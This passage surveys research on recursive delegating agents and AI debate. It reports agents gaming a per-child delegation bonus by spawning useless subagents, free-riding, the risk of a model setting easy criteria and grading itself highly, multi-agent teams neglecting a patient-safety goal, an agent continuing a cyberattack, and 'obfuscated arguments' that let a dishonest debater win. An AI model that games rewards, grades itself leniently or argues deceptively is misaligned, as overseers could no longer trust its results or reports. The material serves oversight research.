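Here s measures success from 0 to 1. The second term is a delegation bonus, scaled by λ, which is zero for an agent without children. If λ is 0.4, an agent that succeeds and has two successful children out of three gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If it fails at its own task, it gets about 0.27. If λ is zero, delegating raises the parent's reward only when the children's answers help it with its own task, because the children's rewards go to the children.

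The success score for a subtask can come from a program that checks the result or from a language model acting as a judge. If neither is available, the subagent can get the root's score.

Reinforcement learning also needs a baseline, so that it can reinforce what went better than expected. The model attempts each root task eight times, which gives eight trees. The baseline for every agent in one tree is the average root reward in the other seven. If four of those seven attempts succeeded and there is no delegation bonus, the baseline is 4/7. A successful agent anywhere in the tree then has an advantage of 1 − 4/7 = 0.43, and a failed one has −0.57. Training makes the successful agent's actions more likely and the failed agent's actions less likely.

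The eight trees contain different subtasks, so the method can't compare several attempts at the same subtask, which would be more natural. Gandhi and colleagues prove that their baseline doesn't bias training, since the other seven trees are independent of the one being scored. The baseline probably does add noise, because when the root task is hard, a copy that completes even a trivial subtask looks much better than expected.

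Subagents can also greatly outnumber root agents and dominate the training. To prevent this, each attempt at level d gets the weight

w_d = N / [(D + 1) × N_d]

where N is the number of attempts in the batch, N_d is the number at level d, and D is the deepest level, counting the root as level 0. Suppose a batch has 10 root agents, 30 children and 60 grandchildren. Their weights are 3.33, 1.11 and 0.56, which gives each level the same total of 33.3.

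### Crafting, reading and web research

The most controlled test used a crafting game called TextCraft-Synth. An agent starts with some materials and must make a target item, which may require making its ingredients first, and their ingredients in turn. In Minecraft, for example, a player needs planks to make a beehive and logs to make planks. The items in TextCraft-Synth are made up, so the experimenters could make these chains of ingredients as long as they liked.

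They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters only on items that take four to six levels of crafting. For comparison, they trained the same model as a single agent that couldn't start copies of itself. They trained and tested both versions twice, once with a context window of 8,000 tokens and once with a window of 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing.

| Levels of crafting | Single agent, 8K window | Recursive agent, 8K window | Single agent, long window | Recursive agent, long window |
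|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 4–6 (as in training) | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| 7–9 | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

Every task fit in the long window, so lack of space does not explain the single agent's 20%. More attempts did not close the gap either. The single agent solved 48% of the hardest tasks at least once when given 25 tries at each. On the hardest tasks that both could solve, the recursive agent took almost three times as many steps but finished in 73 seconds, compared with 180 for the single agent, because most of its copies worked in parallel. Training capped recursion at six levels, but the agents went as deep as ten in testing.

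Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for results like these in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained models on nested calculations, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. One kind of model saw the whole written-out calculation at every step, while the other saw only the subproblem it was working on. On problems like those in training, the first kind matched the second once it had enough data. On calculations only modestly longer, the first kind's accuracy collapsed, while the second kind stayed accurate.

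A model that sees the whole calculation can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that always happened to equal the final answer in training. Hiding the rest of the calculation prevents this. But in Ought's experiments, hiding the rest of the task did a lot of harm. Hiding it seems to help when a subproblem's description is enough to determine its answer, which is true in arithmetic and crafting but often wasn't for a half-finished program or a film review.

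TextCraft-Synth also does most of the splitting for the agent. A recipe lists the ingredients, a lookup function reports how many levels each item needs, and the instructions say that delegating intermediate ingredients is "highly recommended". The agents had to learn when to delegate and how to track quantities, but they didn't have to find a decomposition. A program could also check every subtask perfectly.

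The second test, Oolong-Real, asks questions about very long transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. GPT-5-mini judged the subagents' work, and λ was set to 0.4 to encourage delegation early in training. The recursive agents scored 0.320 on average and the single agents 0.203. But every transcript was longer than the 32,000-token context window used in training, so the single agent couldn't read a whole transcript and learned to search for keywords. It took 13 seconds, compared with 175 for the recursive agent. The judge also had instructions to fail any subagent that relied on keyword searches instead of reading, so the recursive agents partly learned the designers' view of how to do the task.

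DeepDive, the third test, has questions that take a chain of web searches to answer. Recursive agents answered 20 of 50 questions correctly (40%) and single agents 12 (24%), but with so few questions, luck could account for some of the difference. Each search depended on the one before, so almost no copies ran in parallel. On questions that both got right, recursive agents took 233 seconds, compared with 13 for single agents, and used 28 times as many tokens. In a simpler task, finding one relevant email, recursive agents learned faster at first but ended up no better than single agents.

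### Paying agents to delegate

Gandhi and colleagues varied the reward in the crafting game to find out which parts mattered. After 100 training steps, the success rates on tasks of medium difficulty were:

| Subagents' reward | With weighting by depth | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Success on their own subtask | 89% | 75% |
| Success of the root task | 79% | 61% |

When every subagent gets the root agent's reward, a subagent that does its own part well gets less reward if another makes a mistake, and one that contributes nothing is still rewarded when the others succeed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the second problem free-riding.

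Another experiment compared two delegation bonuses, both with λ at 0.4. One was the bonus in the formula above, which depends on the children's success rate, and the other gave 0.4 for each successful child. Under the second rule, the agents launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed, and after step 40 the success rate on the actual tasks fell sharply.

This is reward hacking. When each successful child adds 0.4 to the reward, an agent that fails at its own task but starts ten children on trivial subtasks gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, while an agent that does the task without help gets 1. When the bonus depends on the success rate instead, ten successful children add the same 0.4 as one, so the agent gains no reward by starting more.

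The success rate still leaves a smaller loophole, because an agent can collect the full 0.4 bonus by giving a single child a trivial subtask. The agents did not noticeably exploit this, but the experiment lasted only 50 steps. On DeepDive, where there was no bonus, Gandhi and colleagues told the judge to fail any subagent that passed on nearly its whole task without doing useful work, even if the answer was right.

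Other developers have run into the same problem. According to the survey, agents that get a bonus for working in parallel may start subagents that do nothing useful. To counter this, the developers of the Kimi models added a separate reward term for finished subtasks. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes training a model to reason in parallel branches with a small, capped bonus for speed and a strict token limit, and reports no clear sign of needless branching.

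All these experiments rely on an external reward for the root task. The game checks whether the item exists, and the benchmarks have known answers. If an agent splits a task into subtasks that miss its purpose, it will usually fail the root task, and training will discourage that split. Iterated amplification had no such check. Recursive agents therefore provide evidence that a model can learn to decompose tasks when somebody can already score the result, but they don't test whether a decomposition can define the goal without that score.

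### Agents that write their own criteria

The subtasks are harder to score than the root task because the agents invent them as they go, so there is no answer key. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent agent lists criteria for success before a child agent starts, and gives them weights that add up to 1. The parent can't change the criteria or weights later. When the child finishes, the same model, in a separate call, checks whether the child completed the subtask. If not, the score is zero. Otherwise the model marks each criterion from 0 to 1, and the score is the weighted average.

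The same model thus sets the exam, takes it and marks it. If training rewarded all three together, the model could learn to write easy criteria and award itself high marks. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the writing of criteria separately. They ran the same subtask several times and had a program or an outside judge determine which attempts had really succeeded. For each pair of one success and one failure, the criteria incurred a penalty of

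max(0, δ − s₊ + s₋)

where s₊ is the score they gave the success, s₋ is the score they gave the failure, and δ is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the success scores higher by at least δ.

They tested this on TextCraft-Synth and on a text game in which agents have to coordinate, TextWorld-Sync:

| Training signal | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each subtask, as in Gandhi and colleagues' method | 68.9% | 51.9% |
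| Self-written criteria, no training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Self-written criteria, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

On TextWorld-Sync, self-written criteria helped only after the model had learned to write good ones. The full method also used about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge. Criteria can spread out the scores and still rank failures highest. A different way of training the criteria, which also rewarded spreading out the scores, lowered success on TextCraft-Synth from 74.8% to 65.8%.

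The reward for useful delegation in the last row is the share of the tree's end points (agents without children) that lie below a given delegation. Agents receive it only if the root task succeeds. The gain on TextWorld-Sync was nearly 5 points, although results for the full method varied by several points between runs. Under this reward, an agent that handed its entire task to one child would get the maximum, though Gandhi and colleagues told their judge to penalise such hand-offs. Lyu and colleagues' limit of three levels would keep chains of these hand-offs short.

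Training still depends on outside checks, since a program scores the root task and the criteria rely on verified outcomes for some subtasks. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that self-awarded scores could drift away from real success, and they leave for future work tasks whose final result nobody can verify exactly.

### From short tasks to long ones

Gandhi and colleagues' agents handled longer tasks than they had trained on, and Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied when this happens. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs and carries out its actions. The researchers trained recursive language models on short versions of six tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They trained only the root's behaviour, and the subcalls relied on what the model could already do. The recursive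 models' scores on long tasks rose along with their training scores. A model that read the text directly often did better in training, but much less of its improvement carried over to the long tasks.

A text eight times as long can be split into eight times as many pieces of the same size, so each call gets an input like those in training even though the whole task is new. Iterated amplification similarly requires the question distribution to include the subquestions the overseer will ask. Some strategies also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model trained to search tweets by the stance they took got better at searching AI transcripts for errors.

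This worked much less well when the new tasks had to be split differently. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised one model's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as its score when it read the text directly. That model had learned to delegate less often. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 46.1 to 48.5.

Zhang and colleagues then had a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, study examples of each benchmark, work out a program for splitting such tasks, and build artificial practice tasks that the same program would solve. In some of these, the subcalls were fake and returned correct answers, which reduced the compute needed for practice. After Qwen3.8-27B learned from transcripts that followed the programs, its average rose to 58.5, and it delegated on 97% of tasks, up from 43%. Much of that gain presumably came from decompositions that Opus 5.5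 had designed specifically for these benchmarks. With reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks and no hints, the average reached 52.9.

They also tested whether the trained model could combine the skills it had learned. They chained four tasks so that solving one revealed the next. The model could solve each task separately 97.5% of the time, so if nothing else went wrong it should have finished about 90% of the chains, but it finished 55%. Telling it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47%, while training it on examples of doing so raised the rate to 77.5%.

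### Who is responsible for the whole

These experiments measure whether the agents solved a task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that also had an ethical side, and found that teams can be more effective but less aligned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of this difference.

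In one of the tasks, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

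Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents. The manager and coders all ran on the same model. On a task that involved catching sepsis cases, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs when both used the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so an operator can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another.

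Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix this once they knew. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' did. Adjusting statistically for testing, discovering and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points.

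That may slightly overstate the case. Another model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety document before splitting the work. The document alone did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious. The study covered only Anthropic's models, none of which had been trained to work in these teams.

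Agents can also influence each other more directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

In the sepsis task, each coder could complete its module as specified while the whole program missed patients. The teams usually did better on the cost target, so their work was not simply worse. Splitting the job changed which goal took priority, apparently without anyone in the team choosing that. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between the goals as the intended behaviour. This is reasonable here because a missed case is fatal, but it is still a judgement about what people would want.

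Training might make this problem worse. A subagent whose reward depends only on its own subtask gains nothing by reporting a fault elsewhere. Giving every agent the root agent's reward would give subagents a reason to report such faults, but doing this produced weaker agents in the crafting game. Gandhi and colleagues' tasks each had a single goal that a score could capture, so their experiments could not show whether rewarding subagents separately leads them to neglect the rest of the task.

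## Debate as a path through a decomposed argument

The recursive agents learned from a score for the root task. In debate, the reward comes from a judge, who may understand only a small part of the argument.

### One path instead of the whole tree

A debate follows a single path down the decomposition tree, whereas in amplification an answer depends on every branch. One debater, Alice, states an answer and the subanswers that support it. The other, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice then has to support that subanswer in the same way, and the process repeats until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

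Suppose Alice defends the false total from the earlier multiplication example:

1. Alice claims that 384 × 19 = 7,286, because 300 × 19 = 5,700 and 84 × 19 = 1,586. Bob disputes 84 × 19.
2. Alice claims that 84 × 19 = 1,586, because 80 × 19 = 1,520 and 4 × 19 = 66. Bob disputes 4 × 19.
3. Alice claims that 4 × 19 = 66, because 4 × 10 = 40 and 4 × 9 = 26. Bob disputes 4 × 9.
4. The judge works out that 4 × 9 = 36, and Bob wins.

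The judge has checked three additions and one single-digit product. Alice could have put the mistake somewhere else, but a false total always comes from a false part or a wrong addition. If the total had been right, an honest Alice would have given Bob no false claim to dispute.

The saving grows with the size of the tree. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes in a long range. Alice states a total for each half of the range, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. With about a million numbers, 20 splits lead to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

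One path is evidence about the whole tree only if Bob knows which part of the argument to challenge. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The tree of possible games is enormous, but one game between strong players is still some evidence of which opening moves are good, and much better evidence than a game between beginners.

Debate can also need fewer levels than amplification. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if there is one. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels.

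### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They prove that every problem in the class PSPACE has such a judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves, and computing the state of a simulation after exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone or by checking a single model's answer.

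The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game between Alice and Bob. The question becomes whether Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another good move, and so on until she wins. The judge only has to apply the rules to the finished game.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- The judge applies the rules without error or bias.
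- Nobody can fake the facts that the judge checks at the end.

For debate to be useful in practice, training also has to find nearly perfect play. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start lying again.

They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Even the simulation example works only if each step has only one possible outcome. If the steps are random, Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely to occur together.

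Human judges are another weak point, because a debate can end on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge wrongly rejects. Irving and colleagues suppose that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the method. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), finding out whether people are above that threshold will take experiments with human judges.

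### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke to the judge. The judge then chose the more likely of the two digits.

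| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change digit | Honest player wins, liar names digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest player got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies, so comparing these results with the judge's own accuracy seems fair. Making the liar name a digit in advance accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and most of it with four.

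Many of the successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this. The easiest way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the players could reveal only ink.

The experiment used a search program instead of trained debaters. The program had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the results are for something close to perfect play. The experimenters also decided in advance which player would be honest. The result suggests honesty was the winning strategy in this game, but not that a model would learn it. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

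The players also didn't split a claim into subclaims, and a pixel can't be ambiguous or misleading in the way a sentence can. The game therefore tests whether competing players choose informative evidence, which is only part of what debate requires.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal games, they found lying extremely difficult. For example, if Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass, Alice can ask why there is no green above or below it.

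### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that lying was easier on harder questions. It reported on debates with human debaters and judges about short but tricky physics problems. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Only the debaters understood the physics, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer.

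The dishonest debater often won under the early rules, so the team kept changing them:

| What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoided precise answers and steered the debate away from weak points. | Both sides list their claims and object to each other's. The next round is about one claim and the objection to it. |
| Every claim was true, but together they gave a misleading impression. | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
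| A debater kept returning to the same question. | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the score. |
| For a claim with a 98% chance of being true, a debater who said 99.99% would beat one who said 98% in 98% of cases. | The score rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins. |
| The dishonest debater changed the meaning of a vague statement when challenged. | Debaters can cross-examine each other. |

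The second rule would have helped in Ought's film-review experiment, where rebuttals could only be quotes.

Workers hired online often judged debates carelessly, so the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debates were still hard for them.

Cross-examination deals with ambiguity by asking an earlier copy of a debater what a statement meant. Suppose a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each part is true under some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

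Under the new rule, the opponent can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. A copy of the debater from the moment of the original statement answers, without knowing which part is now in dispute. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If it says no, there is only one prime in the second range. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one suggestion was to have a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answer instead.

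Cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory as well. Barnes and Christiano extended the earlier result from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Roughly, cross-examination holds Alice to a single version of an argument too long to write down. The debaters still need unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Under the improved rules, the dishonest debater could still make a long argument with a mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of containing an error.

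For example, a quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can split the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claim that neither range contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

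They also describe a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

A debater can defend a false claim X by choosing a statement A whose truth is uncertain and splitting X into two claims, "X or A" and "X or not A". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who is unsure about A can't tell which one to dispute. The debater can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false.

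An opponent who could always tell which half contains the false claim would reach that claim in ten choices. If the opponent picks the right half 90% of the time at each split, the debate reaches the false claim 35% of the time. At 70% accuracy this drops to 3%. With random guessing it drops to 0.1%, so the liar would win 99.9% of debates and training would reward lying.

The judge can't solve this problem by spot-checking claims either. Suppose a valid argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely at first, and the judge checks one of the 1,024 claims at random and finds it true. The chance that the argument is valid rises from 50% to 50.02%. To be 90% sure, the judge would have to check 911 claims.

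Finding a flaw in a decomposed argument would be much easier if a false conclusion needed many false steps. If 10% of the steps had to be wrong, checking 22 steps at random would find a mistake about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or its conclusion would hold even if a few steps were wrong.

Banning long arguments would not help, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments about the physics problems reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' probabilities for the claims at the bottom differed by at most about 4 percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

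Experts often know from experience that an answer is right but couldn't write down every step of a proof for a layperson. They might also find an argument's approach to a problem suspicious without being able to justify the suspicion to the judge.

Researchers had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. The new finding in 2020 was that people could build such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question the team studied. The evidence consists of worked examples, without a measured success rate, so it doesn't show how often trained models would find the same strategy. Barnes and Christiano think the problem might limit iterated amplification too, because an overseer could split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree might look just like a good one.

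### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, assume that the task comes with a procedure, which could be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps depend on human judgement. The simplest version works like this:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of each step.
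2. Bob checks the steps and points to one that is wrong, or accepts them all.
3. The judge checks only the step that Bob pointed to.

Bob can find any mistake by going through the list, so honest debaters do only a little more work than the procedure requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

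People don't always agree, so a second version treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

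This version requires that if the probability of every human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of judgements needed to settle a dispute grows with K². If one wrong judgement in a thousand could change the outcome, K might be close to 1,000, and the protocol would save nothing. The published constants are also so large that even with K equal to 1, the judge would take about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the number of judgements grows than of how many a debate would need.

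The protocol also requires a complete argument that Alice can write down in full and people could check at every step. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. An expert's intuition doesn't qualify unless someone can spell it out. The debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

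Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that, with enough computing power to write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate human checkers could read all of it. Bob does much the same job here, but a disputed step goes to real people.

### Prover–estimator debate

A later protocol goes back to following a single path but no longer expects Bob to find the mistake. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Bob state how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

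1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more Bob's estimate agrees with the answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The system uses these probabilities to work out how likely the original answer should be. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains and Bob loses the same amount.
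5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. The possible rewards grow at each level.
6. At the bottom, the judge checks Bob's last estimate against human judgement.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument whose conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false, which is consistent with a 0% estimate for the conclusion. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% estimate for it is off by only 10 points. If Alice does the same thing at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice can't earn much from errors this small.

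A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can still say that exactly one is false. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only 10 points, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if the argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the resulting answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

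Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies found that the drug works. To remove the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 15 of the 60, which means giving each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong. This makes ρ equal to 4, and it would still be 4 with 900 studies in the same proportion. In a chain of 90 deductions that all have to hold, a chance of error of about 1.1% in each is enough to undermine the conclusion, so ρ is 90.

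The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can split the question in a stable way and answer every subclaim correctly, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum reward against any Bob. Second, for every dishonest Alice, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average reward lower. The second part doesn't require stability. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones.

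The extra computing power could still be enormous. The bound on Bob's effort grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in one split. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, so Alice couldn't present 90 studies at once. The guaranteed reward also shrinks to 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels, and detecting such small differences adds a factor of at least 17 million to the bound. Real models might need far less, since these are upper limits from a proof.

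The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing his estimates step by step from the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Ordinary training would still have to find such a Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a well-prepared opponent.

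The definition of stability here comes from the July 2026 version of the paper. Three of the co-authors corrected the original definition after finding that it made the main theorem wrong.

Mathematical proofs are unstable arguments because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having models prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

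### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so it matters how much of a debate a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. A bit is a single 0 or 1 in the question or the debaters' statements.

A calculation can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its two inputs and its output. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

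If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge of a debate has to read at least about log₂(n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed multiple of log₂(n) is also enough for essentially everything in PSPACE. They conclude that a question with a million bits takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This looks a little optimistic, because their formula gives 43 if checking the full debate takes a circuit with n² gates, but that is still very few bits to read.

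However, the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also counts only what the judge reads, while Alice's statement can be as long as the whole calculation. The judge still has to be right about the step Bob names, and a person may need an hour to decide whether a study is flawed, even if the theory counts that as reading a few bits.

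*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent for the same kind of task, in which some steps use human judgement.

### Whether the conditions hold

No experiment seems to have tested any of these theorems on the kind of task they are meant for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Researchers have since run many debates between language models, but usually with simpler rules. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes its protocol from doubly-efficient and prover–estimator debate.

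All the theorems also assume that the judge gets the last step right, or at least reflects what people would say about it. Debate can tolerate random disagreement but not shared mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. This is a realistic worry, because most of Ought's judges missed the same gap in the argument about the Chinese ban.

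Nobody appears to have measured how stable people's or models' arguments are, but the human experiments give some hints. Ought's rule that every step had to pass makes ρ as large as the number of steps. In the honest physics arguments, too, an error in any of a large number of claims could undermine the conclusion. If these arguments are typical, prover–estimator debate would reject many correct arguments unless Alice could find a different way to make them.

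## Language-model debates with weaker judges

Most experiments with language-model debaters test whether a weaker judge recognises the right answer more often after a debate. A few also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed. A debate that makes the judge more accurate can still be a poor training signal, because training teaches the debaters to exploit whatever errors the judge still makes.

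### Stories the judge has not read

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual set-up. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge has not. Each debater defends a different answer and can use quotes that the system verifies. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. In both set-ups, a judge who guesses is right half the time.

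Carro and colleagues summarise the results as mixed. In 2022, short debates about these stories did not help judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question alone.

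The likely reason is that a quote from an unread story gives the judge new information. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY also weakens when the judge can read the passage, so some of that advantage probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

The choice of baseline also matters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every such consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right 74% of the time, the same judge would score 74%. A score of 50% is much easier to beat, but a real AI system would normally argue for its own answer.

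### One critic and eight pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues therefore let the models choose sides. A proposer writes a solution, a critic reads it and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and gets no reply. The original study, from May 2026, used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids.

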